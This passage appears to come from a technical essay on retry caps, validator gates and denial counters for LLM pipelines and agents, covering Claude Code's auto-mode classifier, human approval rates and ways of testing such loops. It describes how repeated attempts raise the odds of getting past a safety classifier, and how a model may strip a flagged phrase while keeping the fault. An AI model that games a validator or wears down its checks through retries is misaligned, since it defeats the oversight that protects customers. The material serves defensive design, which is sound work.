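Telling the model why the gate rejected its draft should raise *a*, the chance that a draft is good and passes. In the earlier experiments with blocked agents, the gains ranged from small to large, depending on the model and the task. When Claude Code blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of getting around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative, but gives no figure. In most sessions the reason is just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

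Feedback can also raise *b*. A model told which phrase caused a rejection may remove the phrase but leave the problem. The accepted draft then looks like a success in the logs, so the share of retries that pass is a poor measure of whether feedback works. The company would need people to review a sample of the drafts that passed after a rejection.

The customer-reply pipeline could write its second draft to address a specific reason for rejection, such as "remove the order number". If that draft failed for the same reason, another attempt would probably fail too, so the pipeline could stop before reaching the cap.

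### Better validators or fewer attempts

The company could check each draft more thoroughly instead of allowing fewer drafts. Zhao and colleagues analyze requiring each draft to pass several independent checks for the same fault. Adding a second, equally accurate check reduces the chance that a hostile request succeeds within three drafts from 5.9% to 0.12%. It also raises the share of ordinary requests that end without a reply from 1.3% to 2.1%, because good drafts can be wrongly rejected by either check.

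Validators often make the same mistakes. In a set of mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges, so a second judge would seldom have caught them. Taking a majority vote among more judges makes the accepted answers less reliable when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found this in the mathematics set but not in a set of science questions.

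The second check should therefore work differently from the first. For personal data, a fixed pattern that matches telephone numbers will make different mistakes from a language model that reads the whole email. The two checks still won't be fully independent, so the improvement will be smaller than calculated. But it should be larger than the improvement from asking a similar model again.

### Claude Code's two counters

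Claude Code has to set a limit for a whole working session, in which the agent may propose hundreds of actions. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. Users can't change either number.

Some blocks are mistakes, so a single block doesn't end the session. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if one mistaken block ended a session, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would end needlessly. Under the actual rule, a mistaken block leads to one retry.

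The low rate comes from checking in two stages. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that reasons about each flagged action then cleared most of them. With the first stage alone, mistakes would use up the allowance of 20 after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. But the second stage also wrongly cleared some overreaching actions, which raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a small sample of 52.

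Both counters are necessary because they catch different patterns. An agent that keeps retrying the same blocked action quickly reaches three blocks in a row. But if the classifier repeatedly blocks two actions and then allows one, the agent never reaches three in a row and could continue forever without a limit on total blocks. In that pattern, a limit of 20 total blocks is reached at the 29th action.

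If blocks occur at random, the limit that matters depends on how frequent they are:

| Share of actions blocked | Average actions until three blocks in a row | Average actions until 20 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 40 |
| 25% | 84 | 80 |
| 10% | 1,110 | 200 |

The first limit catches an agent that is mostly doing the wrong thing, and the limit on the total catches one that does the wrong thing occasionally over a long session. In practice, blocks tend to come in clusters. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. A classifier without that information may make the same mistake several times in a row.

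The total number of blocks accumulates over the whole session and resets only after it reaches 20 and triggers a pause. A pause triggered by three blocks in a row doesn't reset it, so those three still count towards the 20. Resetting the total after every pause, or after every allowed action, would have made it almost useless.

Claude Code doesn't count a denial towards either limit if a separate safety check kept the classifier from reviewing the action, so neither limit can end a series of such denials.

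### When nobody is there to ask

In the engineering article that introduced the rule, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ends the process when an unattended run reaches either limit, because there is no user to ask. According to the November 2026 documentation, however, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, unless the operator has supplied a tool that answers permission requests.

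Under the newer rule, the agent can finish the parts of a task that don't need the blocked action, but the denial counters no longer limit how often it can try. In a test described below, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 30% in three attempts and 90% in 20.

Those figures are probably too high for an agent that repeats the same command, since the classifier will often give the same verdict. They are still a good reason for a company to add its own limit to unattended runs. A small program outside the agent could count the denials and end the run when they reach a fixed number.

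### What the counter should belong to

A per-request counter limits the drafts for each request, but the customer can send the same request again. With three drafts each, ten copies of the hostile request give the model 30 attempts, and the chance that a bad email goes out rises from 5.9% to 45%. A per-session limit has the same weakness if the customer can open a new session. The pipeline therefore also needs a count for each customer account that carries over between requests and sessions.

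Login systems use this kind of counter. By default, business applications built on Mendix's platform block a user after three failed logins in a row, however much time passes between them (*Login Behavior*). The count resets after a successful login or when the system unblocks the user, which by default happens within five to ten minutes.

Two features of this design would be mistakes in a rejection loop. The first is clearing the count of failures after a success. This makes sense for logins because a correct password is good evidence that the right person is logging in. But an accepted email is little evidence that the customer's next request is harmless, and if it cleared the count, somebody could alternate hostile requests with ordinary ones and never reach the limit.

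The automatic unblocking doesn't suit a rejection loop either. It allows at least 432 login attempts a day, which is very few for guessing a good password, but a validator that passes 2% of bad drafts would almost certainly pass at least one in 432 attempts. A pipeline that unblocks accounts automatically has to do so much more slowly, and it is better to have a person decide whether to unblock them.

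Counting only the requests that reach the cap against an account works better than counting every rejected draft, which would punish ordinary customers, whose requests cause about three rejections for every ten emails in this example. An ordinary request reaches the cap 1.3% of the time and a hostile one 94% of the time. Two requests in a row would both reach it by chance in only about one in 5,800 ordinary pairs, compared with 89% of hostile pairs. Some honest customers have several difficult requests, so a staff member should look at the account before blocking it.

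The account's count should include only requests whose drafts the validators rejected. Otherwise, a validator outage would count against every customer who wrote in while it lasted. The counter for a single request still has to include every attempt.

### Why the last rejected draft must not go out

Sending the last draft when the attempts run out would undo the release rule, as described earlier. Zhao and colleagues calculate the price of this policy. The chance of a bad result rises by

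```
(1 − s)^(K−1) × (chance that a draft is bad and rejected)
```

For an ordinary request with a cap of three, sending the last draft despite its rejection adds 0.236² × 0.20 × 0.98, or 1.1 percentage points, to the chance of a bad email, raising it from 0.5% to 1.6%. Five in six of the drafts sent only because the attempts ran out are bad.

For a hostile request, the chance of sending a bad email rises from 5.9% to 100%, because every draft is bad and the pipeline sends one whether or not the validators accept it. The person who sent the request only has to wait for the third rejection. A lower cap makes this worse by shortening the wait.

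Choosing the best of the rejected drafts doesn't solve the problem. Iyengar notes that many systems submit whichever candidate a validator scores highest. That works for a mathematics test, where a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank one, but if every candidate is bad, the highest-scoring one is bad too. A pipeline can use scores to choose among drafts that have passed, but not to accept a draft that was rejected.

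### Refusal, human review and termination

With a cap of three, 448 of the month's requests reach the limit. About 260 of them are ordinary and 188 are hostile. If the pipeline refuses them all with a prewritten message, it sends no bad emails but turns away about 260 honest customers. That may be acceptable if customers can easily call instead.

Handing requests that reach the limit to staff means about 15 a day, which is manageable for most companies that send 20,000 emails a month. A cap of one would raise that to 162 a day. The cap therefore also determines how much attention staff can give each request.

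A human reviewer may be less reliable than the validator whose rejections they review. For Anthropic's August 2026 article, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with an agent that asked permission before acting. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

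Of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, the testers had approved 800. If Claude Code had asked them to confirm its blocks and they had answered the same way, they would have overruled it 85% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. They also saw each command as a routine request, and a person who learns that the system has already blocked an action three times would probably look harder.

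How the company presents the decision may also matter. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may be wrong more often, but people probably also read them more carefully.

For the customer emails, the staff member should therefore see the customer's request, the reasons for the rejections and a clear warning that no draft passed. Asking them to write a reply is safer than giving them the third draft with an "approve" button. The request also needs a deadline, after which the customer gets the prewritten message. Otherwise it could stay in the queue for weeks.

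Termination stops the whole agent instead of one email or action. It suits an unattended agent that has hit its limit, since refusing one action leaves the agent free to try others. But it can leave work half done, for example when the agent has cancelled an order but not yet issued the refund. The program that ends the run should therefore record which steps the agent completed and alert a person. It should not restart the agent automatically with a new allowance of rejections.

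## How are these rules tested?

Developers can test both rules mostly with ordinary software tests that never call a language model. The rules concern the code around the model, so a test can replace the model and the validators with *stubs*, stand-ins that return whatever the developer specifies. Weng and colleagues point out that testing can only sample a real model's behaviour. A stub gives the same reply every time, so any failure is repeatable.

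### A test suite for the customer replies

The suite needs stubs for the model, the two validators and the mail server. The mail stub keeps a list of every email it receives. The tests should check that list rather than the pipeline's log, because a faulty pipeline can log a refusal for an email it has already sent. Xu (2026) used the same arrangement to study interrupted agent actions in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, where the simulated outside system kept its own record of what had happened to it.

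The first tests call `release` with all 25 combinations of two annotation states. An email should go on the list only when both annotations are passes. An annotation can be stale because it has the wrong text, validator version or policy version, or because it has expired, so the suite needs four stale annotations with one fault each. This raises the number of annotation kinds from five to eight and the number of combinations to 64, which still run in well under a second.

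The next tests delete, corrupt or delay one annotation at a time. Each fault can occur when the validator replies, when the pipeline stores the annotation, or when the gate reads it. With two annotations, that gives 18 tests. The developer should run each test twice, once with the fault affecting only the first draft and once with it affecting every draft. When only the first draft is affected, the pipeline should send the second draft. When every draft is affected, the pipeline should request three drafts and then transfer the case to a person.

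Two of these faults, delay and corruption, need extra tests. A delayed annotation for the first draft may arrive while the gate is examining the second, and the gate must treat it as stale. Corruption could change "fail" to "pass", and the gate would accept the result unless the validators sign their annotations. In Xu's experiments, a system that cryptographically sealed its records detected all 89 altered records, and the same system without seals detected none.

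The remaining tests run the whole loop:

| What the stubs do | Drafts requested | Terminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both validators pass the first draft | 1 | Release |
| A validator rejects two drafts and passes the third | 3 | Release |
| A validator rejects every draft | 3 | Transfer to a person |
| A validator raises an exception every time | 3 | Transfer to a person |
| A validator never answers | 3 | Transfer within about four minutes |
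| The program crashes during every draft and restarts | 3 | Transfer to a person |
| The model returns nothing | 3 | Transfer to a person |

The first two rows are needed because a pipeline that refused everything would pass all the other tests. A simulated clock lets the test with the silent validator finish immediately. Every test also needs its own time limit, or an endless loop will hang the suite instead of failing the test.

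The earlier pseudocode fails the last test. An empty email contains no harmful content or personal data, so both validators may well pass it, and the gate would then send the customer a blank message. The drafting function should raise an error when the model returns nothing. If that function itself makes three tries, the test should also check for nine model calls in total.

The tests should require exactly three drafts, because a test for "at most three" would miss a loop that stops too early. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that increased its retry counter twice per attempt and so gave up after half the permitted number.

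### Why existing tests miss endless retries

Many programs already have thousands of tests, but few of those tests make an operation fail repeatedly. Stoica and colleagues examined large data-processing and storage programs written in Java. Close to 10% of the tests ran code that could retry, but temporary errors are so rare on a test machine that a retry almost never happened. Most tests written for retries checked only whether the program caught an error. About 10% of the tests that reached retry code also lowered the retry limit to zero, one or two, so they did not test the real limit.

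Stoica and colleagues built a tool, Wasabi, that reuses these tests. It finds places where a program may retry and makes the same operation fail up to 100 times. If the program is still retrying after 100 failures or 15 minutes, Wasabi reports a missing cap. Real caps seldom exceed 20, well below the 100-failure threshold.

The reused tests found 42 retry bugs of various kinds in eight programs, and analysis of the source code found 87. The two methods had only 20 bugs in common, so a developer gains a lot by using both. Searching the code for loops without an effective bound, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* does, complements tests in the same way.

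Tests should also cover settings. In one of the bugs that Stoica and colleagues studied, a file system stopped retrying only when the number of attempts equalled the configured maximum, so a negative maximum made it retry forever. The customer-reply suite should therefore set the cap to −1 and check that the program rejects it at startup.

### Removing a check to test the tests

A test suite can pass because the code is right or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* distinguishes the two by making a small deliberate mistake in the code and running the suite again. If no test fails, the suite can't detect that mistake.

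| Deliberate mistake | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Refuse only after a fail | 15 of the 25 combinations |
| Loop over the annotations that arrived instead of the required ones | 3 of the 25 combinations |
| Remove the expiry check | Only those with an expired annotation |
| Subtract from `remaining` at the end of each pass | Only those where an error interrupts the pass |
| Remove the refusal for an empty list of required checks | None |

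The last row exposes a gap, because every test so far supplies two required checks. The developer should add one with an empty list.

Some undetected mistakes are less serious. If the developer deletes the line that recognises "fail", the gate classes a fail as unreadable. It still refuses the email but logs a different reason. The pipeline uses that reason to decide whether to rewrite the draft or rerun the validator, so the suite should check it too.

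Xu similarly tested a system with whole safeguards removed. In one test, the program crashed after an action had taken effect but before recording it. The full system then queried the outside system to find out what had happened, and it resolved all 100 cases. Without that step, all 100 stayed uncertain. Neither version repeated an action, so a test suite that checked only for repeated actions would not have detected the missing safeguard.

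Mutation testing only alters existing code, so it can't reveal a missing check and would not have led to a test for blank emails. Finding such omissions requires a separate statement of what the code should do, like the expected contracts that Weng and colleagues compared with real programs.

### Generating inputs at random

In *property-based testing*, the developer writes a rule that must always hold, and a program generates inputs that might break it. For the customer emails, the rule could be that every email on the mail stub's list has two current passes and that no request leads to more than three drafts. The program tries thousands of sequences with odd verdicts, late annotations, crashes and overlapping requests. When a sequence breaks the rule, the program removes steps until it has the shortest sequence that still fails, which makes the fault easier to find.

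According to ACM Queue, Amazon used this method throughout the development of ShardStore, part of its S3 storage service, and combined it with simulated hardware failures.

The method is good at finding combinations that a developer wouldn't think of, but it only tries what its generator can produce. If somebody changed the gate to accept any verdict containing the word "pass", the reply "This email did not pass" would release the email. A generator that strings letters together at random would practically never produce that sentence. The method works better if the developer supplies near misses and real replies from the validators' logs.

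### Why error handlers deserve the most attention

The best-known evidence for testing error handlers predates language models. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems for storing and processing data. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data.

In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that wasn't fatal in itself and then handled it wrongly. Yuan and colleagues sorted these failures by how hard the mistake was to find:

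- 35% involved trivial mistakes, such as a handler that was empty or only wrote to a log. One handler that contained a "TODO" comment brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
- 23% involved mistakes specific to the system that any test running the faulty lines would have exposed.
- 34% involved complex errors that the developers hadn't anticipated.

Simple tests or code reviews could have caught 58% of the more serious failures. Only 25% of the less serious failures involved faulty error handling. These figures don't show how often error handlers are wrong, because errors that a program handles correctly never become failure reports. The systems studied are also old and have little in common with LLM pipelines.

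The result probably still applies to validation pipelines, where a missing annotation is this kind of detected, non-fatal error. Such mistakes may be harder to notice in a pipeline that fails open, because an email that skips a check still arrives normally.

Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. The customer-reply loop has one handler, which ignores the error and continues. This is safe here, though it looks like one of the trivial mistakes, because the program has already lowered the counter and hasn't reached the gate. The exception test confirms this. Logging the error would still be better, so that staff can find out why three drafts failed.

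### Faults in a running system

Stubs leave out the network, the client libraries and the real services, any of which may lose an annotation. *Fault injection* tests these parts by causing failures in a running system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that exchange messages, notes that many faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for testers to wait for them to occur.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can alter, delay or drop a reply, or return an error. In 450 runs with injected faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished over 90% of the runs. The larger of the two models tested withstood the faults no better than the smaller one.

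In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 test scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The usual failure was again an agent confidently using a wrong tool reply, not a crash. A fault-injection test therefore has to examine what the system did, because finishing normally is little evidence that it handled the fault correctly.

AgentCheck also makes faults repeatable. It records the real tools' replies, reruns the agent with one reply altered, and lets the developer test a fix against the same fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from fixed random seeds for the same reason.

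Testing the attempt cap requires a fault that persists across drafts. If the test system dropped 10% of validator replies at random, 19% of drafts would lose at least one annotation, but only about 0.7% of requests would lose one on all three drafts, so the test would hardly ever reach the cap. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on problems reported on GitHub, and 91% of the faults they injected were permanent. Delays and dropped replies made up under 10%, which is probably too few for a validator whose most common fault is a timeout.

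Xu's study comes closest to testing the release rule itself. A version that failed open let through all 100 actions that lacked valid authorisation, and three that failed closed let through none. The simplest of the three ran as fast as the version that failed open. The most complete, which also kept durable records and could recover from crashes, ran at about a seventh of that speed.

Xu also tested a fault that the customer-reply suite doesn't cover, in which the action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. Simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the complete version never did. In the email pipeline, the mail server might accept a message and then time out. The gate's code would raise an exception, the request would have no terminal outcome, and a restart could send the customer a second email. The developer should make the mail stub accept an email without replying,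 then verify that the pipeline checks whether the message arrived before trying again.

### Checking every path

A *model checker* examines every state that a simplified description of the program can reach. The customer-reply loop makes a small example. Here *r* is the number of attempts left, and *h* and *p* are the states of the harmful-content and personal-data annotations:

```
DRAFT(r)       → CHECK(r−1)      if r > 0 and the model returns a draft
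               → DRAFT(r−1)      if r > 0 and the model fails
               → TRANSFERRED     if r = 0
CHECK(r)       → GATE(r, h, p)   for any of the 25 combinations of h and p
               → DRAFT(r)        if a validator raises an exception
GATE(r, h, p)  → RELEASED        if h = PASS and p = PASS
               → DRAFT(r)        otherwise
```

Starting from DRAFT(3), the loop can reach 84 states. The developer asks the checker to confirm two properties:

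1. The loop enters RELEASED only from a gate state where both annotations are PASS.
2. Every path reaches RELEASED or TRANSFERRED within ten moves.

If a property fails, the checker returns a path that violates it. For example, if the developer removes the counter, the checker finds a path that keeps returning to DRAFT without end.

Both properties are easy to confirm by eye in a model this small. A checker becomes useful once the model includes restarts, late annotations and several requests at once, because there are soon too many possible orderings for a person to follow.

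*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts such a graph from programs built with four agent frameworks. To find out whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without human approval, it deletes the approval steps from the graph and checks whether the tool is still reachable. The same method works for a release gate. If any path still leads to the mail server after the gate is deleted, that path bypasses the gate.

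Another check confirms that every reachable step has some path to an exit. A rejection loop without a cap passes this check because each draft could be accepted, but the loop could keep rejecting drafts forever. To guarantee that the program will end, the developer needs the stronger property that every path ends.

A model checker covers all the cases in its model, but the model may not match the code. If the code turns a timeout into a pass before writing the annotation, as Gemini CLI's policy check did, a model with a separate "missing" state will look safe. Xavier and colleagues warn that their results don't hold if a program changes its own graph while running.

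The properties can be wrong too. The survey by Dantas and colleagues cites a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A company that has a model write its properties should have a person check them.

### What a run without failures proves

For fixed code and stubs, running the same test 1,000 times proves no more than running it once. Tests with real models or random faults are different, because each run is a sample. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is given by

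```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

Ma and colleagues saw ARGUS lose no protection in 576 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.5%. At that rate, a company sending 20,000 emails a month would have roughly 100 failures. To show that the rate is below one failure a month, the company would need about 60,000 independent runs without a failure.

Runs are often not independent, which makes the bound too low. Xu's 100 trials without valid authorisation came from only six constructed cases. Treating them as 100 independent runs gives an upper bound of 3%. If repeating a case adds no information, the sample is effectively six runs, and the exact formula gives 39%. Xu warns readers not to treat repeated trials as separate cases.

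The bound also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, which may not be true of an attacker's.

### Checks in production

Some faults appear only in daily use, so the pipeline needs monitoring after release. The most useful number is probably the daily count of missing annotations for each validator, with separate counts for unreadable and stale ones. In the earlier example, 100 checks a month time out by accident, or about 3.3 a day. If timeouts are independent, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 14 months, so ten is a reasonable alert threshold.

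The company should also investigate a count of zero. One day without a timeout is normal, but a whole week without one would be extremely unlikely at this rate. The validator may have improved, or a new library version may be replacing missing values with a default.

A second check compares releases with annotations. Every night, a separate program goes through the mail server's log and looks for two current passes for each email. An email without them probably bypassed the gate, perhaps through a new feature that sends its own messages. The check can't recall the email, but it limits the problem to a day instead of months. It also covers every email, so the sampling bound doesn't apply.

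The comparison program shouldn't reuse the gate's code, or it will repeat the gate's mistakes. Its developer can test it by adding an email without annotations to a copy of the log and checking that the program reports it.

Finally, the company can switch a validator off on purpose. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes *chaos engineering*, the practice of causing controlled faults in a live system to test a prediction about how it will respond. Here the company predicts that no unchecked email will go out. It also predicts that an alert will reach the right person and that staff can handle the queue, and only a drill tests these two predictions.

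A drill that switches off the validator could itself leak customer data if the gate fails open. About 28 requests arrive in an average hour, and one draft in 500 contains another customer's data, so an hour's drill would then have about a 5% chance of leaking an address. The first drill should therefore send its emails to a stub. Later drills can use the real mail server, at a quiet time and with somebody ready to switch the validator back on.
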